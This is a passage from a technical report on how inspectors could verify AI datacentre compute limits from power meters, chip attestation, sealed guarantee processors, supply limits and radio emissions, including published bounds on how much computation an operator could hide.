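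Rack meters include all of this, apart from cooling equipment outside the rack. An air-cooled server's total includes the power its fans use, while a liquid-cooled server relies on pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building. Two clusters that differ only in cooling can therefore show different rack readings for the same computation.

Feeders carry hundreds of amperes, more than most precision meters can measure directly. The meter is therefore usually connected through a current transformer, a ring around the cable that produces a small current proportional to the large one. The transformer adds its own error, so the declared tolerance has to cover the combined error of the transformer and the meter.

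### How MLPerf and the Green500 specify measurement

Two benchmarks already have rules for what counts as an acceptable power measurement. MLPerf Power compares the energy efficiency of AI systems, and its organisers describe its rules in *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024). Companies testing systems that run trained models must use an external power analyser certified by SPEC, which sets computer benchmarks. SPEC's *PTDaemon® Interface* bans current sensors outside the analyser and automatic switching between measuring ranges.

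MLPerf relaxes these requirements for training on large clusters. Tschand and colleagues consider ordinary meters impractical for clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, and accept the hardware's own power readings plus an estimate for the network switches. The switches are hard to measure because cloud companies often don't want competitors to learn how their networks are laid out. The benchmark leaves out shared cooling because no one has found a fair way to divide it among jobs. An inspector would face the same obstacles, except that a ceiling on a whole feeder doesn't require dividing anything among jobs.

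The Green500 rules define three levels of measurement quality, which the EE HPC WG, a working group of supercomputer specialists, set out in *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest meter error | 5% | 2% | 1%, or a meter good enough for billing |
| Servers measured | 40 kW, or the largest of 2 kW, a tenth of the system or 15 servers | The largest of 10 kW, an eighth of the system or 15 servers | All |
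| Other equipment | Network only, measured or estimated | Everything in use, measured or estimated | Everything in use, measured |
| Method | Average of power readings | Average of power readings, plus a series over the whole run | Difference between two energy totals |

At Levels 1 and 2, the meter must sample power at least once a second. An inspector would need something close to Level 3, because if the meter covered only an eighth of the servers, the operator could run the rest faster.

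Honest participants can also get inaccurate results at the lower levels. A study of eight supercomputer centres, summarised on the working group's page *HPC System Power & Energy Measurement Methodology for Benchmarking*, found that the rules then in force allowed results to vary by up to 20% depending on when measurements were taken. Sampling too few servers added another 10–15%.

Few supercomputers have reached Level 3. *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions* (Bates, Feng and colleagues, 2021) counted 182 measured power figures for the June 2021 list, of which 14 were at Level 3, and 318 figures derived another way. Taking part is voluntary and a poor measurement has few consequences, so these numbers probably understate how well operators could measure power if a regulator required it.

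### What a 1% error is worth in accelerators

In the example declaration, 1,000 accelerators rated at 700 watts run at 60% of their rated power and draw 420 kilowatts. A 1% meter error is 4.2 kilowatts, enough to hide six extra accelerators running at full power. The operator could instead return 15 of the declared accelerators to full power without a detectable breach, because raising each from 420 to 700 watts adds only 280 watts.

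If the only evidence came from the GPUs' own sensors and all of them read 5% low, the error would be about 21 kilowatts, enough to run 30 unthrottled accelerators. Independent errors would mostly cancel out. Under the Green500 rules, the combined error is each meter's error divided by the square root of the number of meters, if each meter covers the same share of the system. For 1,000 sensors with a 5% error, the combined error is 0.16%, or about the power of one accelerator.

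But the Green500 allows this calculation only for meters with an error of 3% or less, which rules out the GPU sensors. The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated. Yang and colleagues warn that errors across thousands of GPUs might not average out, for instance if many cards used resistors from the same slightly faulty batch.

Moving the meter to the feeder removes the sensor problem, but the reading then includes the power used by the rest of each server. If each of the 250 servers resembles Kocher and colleagues' machine, this adds at least 196 kilowatts, not counting processors and memory. A 1% error on the total of 616 kilowatts equals the power of almost nine accelerators at full power. The allowance for the rest of the server adds a larger uncertainty. If the unexplained power in each server can be anything from 783 to 941 watts, the total can vary by 40 kilowatts, enough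 for 56 accelerators at full power. The inspector would do better to measure each type of server under several kinds of load beforehand than to buy a more precise meter.

Metering at the utility connection widens the margin because the reading includes power for cooling. According to a 2020 average cited by Kocher and colleagues, a data centre used 1.58 times as much power as its computing equipment. New AI sites are probably more efficient, but at that ratio the 616 kilowatts would become 973. If cold weather then cut the power for cooling and other overheads by a tenth, the operator could run 51 more accelerators at full power under the same ceiling.

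A given percentage error also matters more at a larger site. After its full promised cut, the Georgia campus would draw about 2,200 megawatts, so a 1% error would be 22 megawatts. That is enough to run more than 15,000 700-watt accelerators, even if each needed another 700 watts for its server and cooling.

Metering smaller groups separately reduces the problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and 16 H100s draw 11.2 kilowatts at full power. A meter accurate to 1% can reliably detect that much extra power only on a circuit that draws less than about 1.1 megawatts, so a 2,200-megawatt campus would need around 2,000 meters. The meters would cost little compared with the accelerators, and data centres already divide their supply among many circuits.

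### Who should own the meters

The operator usually controls the meters closest to the chips, and its hardware suppliers write the firmware for those meters. The utility owns the meter at the grid connection and bills from it, so the utility has its own reasons to keep it accurate. That meter's reading is the only one in the table that the operator does not normally handle, but it also shows the least about which machines are running.

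The inspector could install its own meters on the feeders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power sensors outside the chips among six possible ways to verify an agreement between countries. Both sides would vet the sensors, which they could fit to existing data centres. The paper lists suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures as things that someone still has to design, manufacture or find among existing products.

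Until then, an inspector can compare the meters that already exist. The researchers checked the GPUs' figures against rack readings supplied by the data-centre company Nebius in London and by Oracle in Ashburn. In any minute, the feeder should carry slightly more power than the racks' total, and each rack should draw more than its GPUs report. These differences should change little from day to day, but one will shift if a sensor drifts or someone connects an unlisted server. The comparison detects unintentional faults well, though an operator that controls several of the meters could adjust them together.

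## Working out how much computation a power reading allows

To check a limit on an AI system's computing rate with an electricity meter, an inspector needs to know how much energy each operation uses. If every operation used the same amount, the inspector could subtract the machine's idle power from the measured power and divide the rest by the energy per operation to get the computing rate. But the energy per operation depends on choices by the operator that the meter does not record, so the same reading is consistent with a wide range of computing rates.

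Each operation uses little enough energy to measure in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that does a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each uses 1 watt to do them.

### Why watts do not fix the number of operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the cost varies on an NVIDIA A100. They ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 ways, combining five number formats, two ways of storing the data and six kinds of data. The cheapest run used 0.786 pJ per operation and the most expensive used 19.5 pJ. Comparing runs that differed in only one respect gave the size of each effect:

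| What the operator changes | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit numbers | 13.5-fold |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88-fold |
| Whether the data stays in the chip's cache or comes from main memory | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | About 1.5-fold (assumed) |

Number format has the largest effect because an 8-bit multiplication needs much smaller circuits than a 32-bit one. Newer chips support formats that use even less power. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) recorded about 46 watts on a Blackwell GPU working with 8-bit numbers and 16.75 watts with 4-bit numbers.

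A chip uses less power multiplying zeros than multiplying numbers whose bits keep flipping, because fewer circuits switch. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* that an A100's power could vary by up to 67% when only the values in the matrices changed.

Data that takes less power to process can also make a chip run faster. *ZYFA* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X ran the same loop of instructions at 2.34 GHz with constant data and at 1.91–1.97 GHz with random bits, although the board never reached its power limit. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that the MI300A processed zeros up to 44.5% faster. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) found that data values also affected the speed of matrix multiplication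 on NVIDIA's B300.

Memory made little difference in the A100 tests because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Decode reuses numbers far less. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) puts the energy used by an H100 at 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit read from main memory, so fetching one 16-bit weight takes about 187 pJ. When a model decodes one answer at a time, it does only two operations with that weight, so each operation takes about 94 pJ, including its share of the fetch. In prefill with a 4,096-token prompt, the same fetch serves 8,192 operations, and each takes about 0.54 pJ. The same amount of energy could therefore support roughly 170 times as many operations in prefill as in decode.

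Kimpson and colleagues could not measure the effect of voltage, because the computing cluster they used did not let them set the clock. They assumed voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which makes the switching energy at the highest voltage (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5, times that at the lowest.

With an honest operator, the conversion can still be quite accurate. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted how much energy matrix programs would use on a B200. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a worst error of 25%. Counting each kind of data transfer separately and allowing for changes in voltage reduced the average error to 0.69%. But the researchers took the counts from the chip's own counters and chose the data themselves, and an inspector who distrusts the operator can't rely on those counters or choose the data.

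### Estimating operations from power

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to check a data centre's computation with external sensors in 2025. The simplest counts the hours for which the chips were active and compares them with the hours the declared work should have needed if the operator ran it efficiently. Another compares the pattern of power over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. The most direct one estimates the number of operations, N, from power:

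N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the chip's power at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations it does per joule. The inspector would estimate e(t) from the kind of work, the temperature, the cooling and tests on similar chips.

Baker and colleagues thought this estimate might have only a small error if the inspector knew what kind of work the chip was doing. Without that knowledge, a reading gives what they call a "menu of options": one number of operations if the chip was training a model, for example, and another if it was running one. The operator then has to show the results of one of those options.

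An operator could exploit the fact that different jobs can fit the same power reading. In a simplified example from the paper, one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another's fits 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator does the 200-operation job on each server but declares the 100-operation job. It can produce results for all 200 declared operations, and has done another 200 in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest rejecting such inefficient combinations, which would catch this trick because an honest operator would have swapped the jobs between the servers.

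The paper suggests narrowing the estimate by assuming that operators run their chips as fast as power and temperature allow, but this assumption fails when an operator deliberately throttles them. Counting active hours has the same problem. A chip at half speed takes twice as long to do its declared work, so half of its active time would look undeclared to an inspector who assumed full speed. The inspector could allow for the slower speed, but only after confirming that the chip ran at it.

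### Two limits on hidden computation

Kimpson and colleagues, including the lead author of the 2025 paper, calculated the most computation an operator could hide from a power meter. They assume the meter is perfect and beyond the operator's control, and that the inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran. The operator still chooses the data, the clock rate, the chip's idle state and the format of any hidden work.

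Over the period that the inspector checks, the energy a machine uses has three parts:

E = r_d N_d + r_h N_h + E₀

N_d is the number of declared operations and N_h is the number of hidden ones. r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation of each kind. E₀ is the overhead, the energy the machine would use even if it did no arithmetic. The inspector sees only the total energy, E.

An honest operator might have run the declared work with expensive data, at a cost of r_max per operation, on a machine with the highest possible overhead, E_max. The inspector therefore has to accept any reading up to

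r_max N_d + E_max

A lower reading is no cause for suspicion, because hidden work can only add energy.

A dishonest operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_min per operation, and keeps the overhead down to E_min. It can then spend the energy it has saved on hidden operations, again choosing the cheapest kind:

N_h ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × N_d + (E_max − E_min)] ÷ r_h

This is the energy limit. It rises with the amount of declared work because each declared operation adds uncertainty, which gives the operator more room to hide undeclared work.

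Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work uses a share u of the chip's capacity, only 1 − u is left. The operator can use that remainder for operations in a faster number format. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so hidden 8-bit work can run at twice the rate of declared 16-bit work.

To compare the two limits, Kimpson and colleagues divide both by the number of operations that the machine could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. The unit is then one machine:

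energy limit = u × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_h + (P_max − P_min) ÷ (r_h × F)

capacity limit = (1 − u) × k

P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest overhead in watts, F is the peak rate in the declared format, and k is the hidden format's peak rate divided by F. The operator has to stay within both limits, so the smaller one bounds hidden computation. As declared utilisation increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, so the bound is highest where the two are equal.

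### The bound for an A100

The values in the formula came from three measurements. For declared work on 16-bit numbers, the 60-way test gave an energy of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mostly on the data. This assumes that the inspector can confirm both the work and the number format.

To find the overhead, the researchers measured the card's power draw in several idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold, before any program had opened it, and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for the sensor's error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, a span of 41.2 watts.

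The researchers used a different test to measure the energy used by hidden work. In each ten-second run, the A100 spent 30% of the time on a fixed amount of declared work, then multiplied matrices of zeros as the hidden work and sat idle for the rest. They varied only the number of hidden multiplications and found that each extra operation added about 0.53 pJ for 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit numbers. They used the lower ends of the statistical margins, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ. These figures are lower than those in the 60-way test because they exclude the chip's background power, which it draws whether or not it does the extra work.

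With hidden 8-bit work, the two limits meet when declared utilisation is 42%, and the bound is 1.16 machines. At that point the A100 is doing 131 trillion declared operations a second. The uncertainty of 1.09 pJ on each operation amounts to 143 watts, and the overhead adds another 41 watts. At 0.51 pJ per operation, those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second, which is more than the chip's maximum rate for 16-bit operations. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers too, the worst case would be 0.66 machines.

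The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, and no one has shown that an operator could reach it. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and that the chip reaches its published peak rates. In these tests, the A100 reached only 247 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 308 trillion on 8-bit ones. With those rates in the formula, the worst case falls to 0.91.

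Kimpson and colleagues constructed pairs of ten-second runs on another A100 to see how much of this room an operator could use in practice. The honest run did its declared work on data that took more energy to process, then idled. The dishonest run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit work until it had used about as much energy as the honest run.

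| Declared utilisation | Hidden computation in the matched run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 machines |
| 15% | 0.29 machines |
| 21.6% | 0.41 machines |

In the first pair, the honest run used 1,291 joules and the dishonest run used 1,279. All the dishonest runs stayed below the inspector's alarm threshold. In the last pair, the chip did almost twice as much hidden work as declared work, but the formula allows even more hidden work at that utilisation, equivalent to 0.72 machines. Above a utilisation of about 24%, the hidden work did not fit into the ten seconds.

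Given the measured energy use per operation, a power meter can miss at least 0.41 and at most 1.16 machines' worth of hidden computation. The matched runs are the stronger evidence because they were done on a real chip. But their hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which does no useful work. The runs therefore show that a power reading can't establish how many operations ran, but not that an operator could hide the same amount of useful work.

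### What other checks add

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the bound would fall if the inspector knew more. Each row of the table keeps everything above it:

| Added check or assumption | What has to be true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work and its 16-bit format confirmed | The inspector has a trustworthy way to confirm both | 1.16 machines |
| The inspector runs the declared work again | The clock and memory use are known, and the inspector's chips use nearly the same energy | 0.34 |
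| Hidden work costs as much as part of a real language model | The operator has no cheaper useful work to hide | 0.071 |
| The chip is warm | It was running throughout, with its data in memory | 0.059 |

The inspector can rerun the declared work with the original data and measure its energy per operation, instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the inspector's chips and the operator's. Measurements of energy per operation on three other A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and the researchers assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ. If the inspector had to use another maker's chips and the gap were 0.2 pJ, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

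All this depends on knowing the clock rate, because it indicates the voltage. If the operator ran the work at a low voltage and the inspector repeats it at a high one, the original run used less energy than the repeat, and the difference could have powered hidden work. With the assumed 1.5-fold effect of voltage, an inspector who can't observe the clock rate gets a bound of about 1 machine, hardly better than before repeating the work. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock rate is ready for use.

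The largest reduction comes from assuming that each hidden operation uses as much energy as one in a real language model. The researchers converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Each operation added at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy allows about a fifth as many operations. The researchers note that other useful work might use less energy. An operator hiding computation would have good reason to look for such work, for instance by using a model with many zero weights.

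This assumption helps even without the repeated run. Putting 2.53 pJ into the formula for the first row, with nothing else changed, lowers the worst case from 1.16 machines to about 0.40, though the paper does not report this combination. Much of the original figure therefore consists of operations that use too little energy to be worth hiding.

The last step raises the lowest possible overhead from 59.8 to 69.7 watts, because a chip that has been working can't draw as little power as a cold one. Uncertainty about the overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059. A trusted measurement of the overhead would halve the bound to 0.030.

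An inspector could instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. This gives 0.66 machines without the repeated run and 0.23 with it. The authors consider the assumption reasonable for secret training because they do not think 8-bit integers are workable for training an advanced model from scratch. It is less suitable for a deployed system, since models often use 8-bit numbers when they are only answering questions.

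### From one chip to a data centre

All the measurements come from one GPU model, the A100, with one driver version on one computing cluster. The A100 dates from 2020, and newer chips have different number formats and use different amounts of energy per operation. The formula applies to them, but someone would have to measure its numbers again.

The researchers also read the energy from the A100's own counter, although the method is meant for a meter that the operator doesn't control. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter. An outside meter would include the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply as well, which would widen the range of possible overhead and raise the bound.

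For throttling, the most important gap is the lack of a test at different clock rates. The chip stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, near the top of its range, throughout the 60-way test. An operator who can lower the voltage could make both declared and hidden operations use less energy than any in the test, so 1.16 may be too low as a worst case.

There is no formula yet for a whole facility, where the operator also decides how to divide the declared work among chips. If the best figure of 0.059 carried over unchanged, the operator of a fairly small site with 1,000 A100s could hide the work of 59 of them, even with every check in the table. That is more than the largest group of chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, which is 16 H100s, or about 51 A100s by peak 16-bit rate.

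Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a site is doing. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often a search for AI training in power data would raise false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured this in October using simulated data. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computation and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results. A program that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a site that had declared only inference (running finished models), with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

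The researchers' best method of disguising the rhythm was to vary the amount of work in each training step. About 13% of runs disguised this way were still undetected after a day, but in a test with a very small model, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is, especially for inference, which the researchers had no facility measurements to check against.

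This method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. One-minute averages work for a power envelope, but they would erase the rhythm of the training steps, and a battery between the chips and the meter could do the same. A throttle would lengthen each training step, so the inspector would also have to search for slower rhythms. The method can only detect that training is happening, and can't measure how much computation a declared inference service is doing.

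### What the bound means for a reduced mode

Kimpson and colleagues do not discuss throttling, but their figures can be applied to it. Suppose an operator declares that an A100 is doing 16-bit work at half of its peak rate. Declared utilisation is then 50%. With hidden 8-bit work and no further checks, the formula gives these limits in machines:

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
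|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% the bound is one whole machine, because the chip can run 8-bit operations at twice the rate during the unused half of its time. The energy limit is higher, so the meter does not constrain the operator. Any uncertainty about voltage would raise the energy limit further but leave the bound at 1.00. At 100% the chip has no time for hidden work, whatever the meter reads.

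A reduced mode is useful because it leaves computing capacity unused, but this also makes it hard to check, since the inspector has to establish that the capacity stayed unused. The inspector doesn't have to do this for a machine that is fully occupied with confirmed work.

The extra checks do help at half speed. Repeating the declared work lowers the bound from 1.00 to about 0.31 machines. With the transformer energy figure it falls to about 0.062, and with a warm chip to about 0.050. Since the declared work is half a machine's worth, the last figure means the system could be doing about 10% more computation than the operator declares. That would be accurate enough for many rules, if the inspector could meet all the conditions.

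An operator could avoid much of the problem by switching off half of its machines and running the rest at full speed. The total rate would be the same, but the inspector would only have to confirm that the switched-off half had no power. This would remove the hidden capacity of those machines, but in practice the running machines would still have some. According to Baker and colleagues, training commonly achieves about 50% of a chip's theoretical peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. By this measure, an ordinary full-speed training run already looks like a half-speed mode, and the bound on each running machine's hidden capacity is still about 1.00.

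### What a 200-watt ceiling allows

If the operator declares a maximum power instead of an amount of work, the calculation is simpler. An A100 rated at 400 watts and held to 200 has at most 140.2 watts left for arithmetic, after the lowest measured overhead of 59.8. Dividing by the energy per operation gives the computing rate:

| Kind of work | Energy per operation | Rate at 200 watts |
|---|---|---|
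| 16-bit multiplication of zeros | 0.76 pJ | 184 trillion operations a second |
| Language-model layer, mostly 8-bit | 2.53 pJ | 55 trillion operations a second |

The first rate is 59% of the chip's 16-bit peak and more than three times the second rate, although the chip draws the same power at both. A 200-watt power limit therefore cannot restrict the chip to 55 trillion operations a second.

These rates are rough. A busy chip has a higher overhead than a cold one, which would reduce them. But the controller would probably lower the voltage to stay within 200 watts, which would increase them because each operation would use less energy. Better software would also increase them slightly. By reducing the energy used to move data, Liu and colleagues ran a B200 about 5% faster than NVIDIA's best software did under the same power cap.

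In *The Joule Point*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) tested how power caps affect 20 models, most of them for image recognition. On large GPUs, the models used the least energy per result with a cap of 43–46% of rated power, and each request took only about 1.2 times as long as without a cap. For an A100, that cap is 172–184 watts, so with a 200-watt cap these models would probably keep more than 80% of their full speed.

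One advantage of a ceiling over a declaration of work is that it also limits hidden computation, which has to share the same 200 watts as the declared work. An operator whose declared work uses all 200 watts has no power left for anything else. If the declared work draws only 150 watts, the other 50 could power 98 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 pJ each, or 20 trillion at the energy per operation of the language-model layer. Setting the ceiling closer to what the declared work needs therefore reduces how much the operator can hide.

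Confirming the clock rate would improve both calculations. If an A100 really runs at half its top clock rate, its peak on 16-bit numbers is 156 trillion operations a second instead of 312 trillion, and declared work at that rate would leave no spare capacity. The inspector could also use the clock rate to estimate the voltage, which is needed to repeat the declared work and bring the bound below 1 machine.

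## Confirming that the chips really run slower

An inspector can show that a chip is fast by timing it on a task, but this test can't show that a chip is slow. A chip that completes N operations in t seconds can do at least N ÷ t operations per second. An operator that declares a reduced mode is claiming an upper limit on its chips' speed, which the test can't confirm because a fast chip can always deliver its answer late.

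A timed test can disprove a claim that a chip is throttled, but it cannot confirm one. Multiplying two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, for example, takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. An H100 working at its peak 16-bit rate would need 71 milliseconds, or 142 at half its clock rate. An answer after 71 milliseconds proves that the chip was running at full speed. An answer after 142 milliseconds could come from a slowed chip, or from a full-speed chip that finished in half the time and spent the rest on something else.

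To confirm that the chips run slower, the inspector needs a trustworthy record of their clock speed or the work they did, a physical limit on the machine, or evidence that the chips had no spare capacity.

| Method | What it would show | What the inspector has to trust | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed readings from the chip | Clock rate | The manufacturer and its firmware | Chips sign their software versions, not their clock rate |
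| Separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Operations done | The processor, its data and the enclosure | A prototype measures power |
| Limited power supply | Most power the machines can draw | That no other supply reaches them | Ordinary equipment |
| Radio emissions | Clock rate | That the antenna picks up every chip | An idea for research |
| Timed tasks | Minimum speed | That the declared chip did the task | Tested on two GPU models |
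| Filling the spare capacity | Little room for hidden work | The chip's stated maximum rate | Suitable tasks exist |
| Sealing machines | Sealed machines do nothing | Seals, cameras and a complete list of machines | Possible now |

### Signed readings from the chip

Recent accelerators can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about their identity, firmware or state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes how the process works. Code stored permanently in the GPU runs first. The GPU then combines a secret built into the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A verifier confirms from the GPU's certificates that NVIDIA made it, then requests a report, which contains the firmware measurements and the firmware and driver versions. If any measurement differs from a list of approved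 values, the GPU fails the check.

None of those items is a clock rate or a power cap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, so raising the clock rate after launch would presumably not change the attestation report. Kimpson and colleagues consider signed clock readings not yet ready for use.

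If manufacturers add such readings, a running total of clock cycles would be more useful than the clock rate at one moment, because the operator could change the rate between readings. Suppose a chip can do at most k operations per cycle, and its signed total rises from c₁ to c₂. The number of operations it did, N, is then limited:

N ≤ k × (c₂ − c₁)

An A100 can do at most about 221,000 operations per clock cycle (k) with 16-bit numbers. At 705 MHz, half its top clock rate, it runs 2.5 trillion cycles an hour and can do at most 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time. With 8-bit numbers k doubles, so even a perfect clock record would need an accompanying rule about number formats.

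Existing attestation could help sooner if a manufacturer wrote firmware that capped the clock rate. The attestation report would show which firmware version was running, and the inspector would reject any other version. This check would also have caught the genuinely signed driver that undid NVIDIA's mining limiter. Some chips already accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and some also block a return to older versions, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect changing the firmware to take substantial help from chip designers.

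Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which applies attestation to safety audits, a company running the machines could fake the result only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer. A domestic regulator might accept the risk of collusion, but a rival government might not.

Readings that the chip doesn't sign are much weaker evidence. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed log, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. People with physical access to the hardware have also broken attestation itself.

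### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose moving the measurement off the accelerator to a small "guarantee processor" that would monitor how the operator uses the accelerator. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor could draw on the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, activity counters and power use. It would also have its own reliable clock, so it could calculate the rate of operations.

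In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way to the accelerator. Hidden work would then have to pass through it too, which a timed test can't ensure. The processor would still have to work out how much computation the instructions cause, because a short program can keep a GPU busy for hours. It could recheck a sample of the results, and Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's many cores.

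The closer the interlock is to the chip's arithmetic units, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively. They suggest replacing the network card in existing servers, because operators can do this without a redesign of the accelerator. But a network card handles only traffic that leaves the server, so it would have to read the GPU's memory to detect work that stays inside the server.

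The guarantee processor could also enforce the limit through licences, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. In Petrie's licensing design, as Ansari describes it, each computation reduces an allowance in the licence. An inspector could issue an A100 a licence for 5.6 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations every hour, which would limit its average rate to half its peak. As with a power envelope, a long interval would allow bursts at full speed, so each licence should last a minute or less.

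The enclosure's required strength depends on its purpose. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if the inspector only has to find out whether the operator kept to the reduced mode. Preventing the operator from leaving that mode requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator when it detects an intrusion. Ansari draws an analogy with nuclear inspections and considers tamper evidence the right standard for treaties because no hardware is completely tamper-proof.

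Building either kind around an accelerator is difficult because each chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure the size of a whole rack would be easier to design, but someone would have to open it when a chip failed, unless it contained spares. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest tamper-resistance rating under a US government standard. All four are much smaller than an AI server. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers as an open problem.

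Petrie and Aarne wanted the whole system ready for large-scale use by 2027. The prototype they describe measures power from outside the accelerator, so it gives the inspector a better power record but does not yet count operations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built guarantee processors into new accelerators, those chips would displace the old ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the work began. If it began at the end of 2026, the replacement would be complete between 2030 and 2034.

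In November 2026, AMD announced a tamper-resistant chip with a layer of sensors bonded to its back. The chip won't start if someone removes or tampers with that layer (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). It is meant for uses such as defence and data-centre networking, not for training large models. But customers can reconfigure its circuits, and Petrie and Aarne suggest using reconfigurable chips for the guarantee processor because outsiders can audit the configuration. A chip like AMD's might therefore be able to monitor an accelerator, though it could not replace one.

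### A supply that cannot deliver more

An inspector can limit power without trusting any software by limiting what the electrical supply can deliver. Many racks draw power from a shelf that holds several supply modules, and removing half of the modules roughly halves the shelf's maximum output. If the servers draw more than that, the shelf's protection cuts them off, so the operator has to set power caps low enough to avoid a shutdown. An ordinary circuit breaker is a cruder limit because it can carry a small overload for a long time before it opens.

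The parts are cheap and already in use, but the inspector has to seal them and check for other sources of power. Racks commonly have two separate feeds, each able to carry the whole load if the other fails, so limiting only one would not stop the rack from drawing full power. Some racks also contain batteries.

This method confirms that power use stays within a declared limit, but it doesn't confirm the clock rate, so it has the same weaknesses as any power limit. The Erlangen tests suggest that an H100 serving a small language model at half its rated power would keep about three-quarters of its output. A rack with half its usual power supply can also still run half of its GPUs at full speed.

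### Reading the clock from radio emissions

Circuits that switch at a fixed frequency emit weak radio waves at that frequency and its multiples, so Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect a GPU's clock frequency. The inspector would then also know the voltage, which they need to rerun the declared work. The antenna would belong to the inspector and could be added to an existing data centre. Other researchers have measured magnetic emissions from the circuits that power a GPU, but Kimpson and colleagues left measuring the clock frequency to future work.

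Researchers have already built fast sensors that work outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses hardware from the company Amodo Design to measure the current flowing into an H200 GPU 10 million times a second. That is far faster than an electricity meter, but too slow to follow the chip's clock. A sensor has to take at least two readings per cycle, so following an H200 at its top clock rate of 1,980 MHz would take about 4 billion readings a second. Radio receivers can work at such frequencies by other means, but someone would have to show that they can pick out one GPU in a crowded rack.

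A signal at the declared clock rate might come from one slowed chip among dozens, so the inspector would also have to show that no chip was emitting at a higher frequency. Failing to detect a higher frequency would not prove this, because metal could be blocking the signal from a fast chip. Before relying on the antenna, the inspector would need to run each chip at several known clock rates and confirm that the antenna detected the signal each time.

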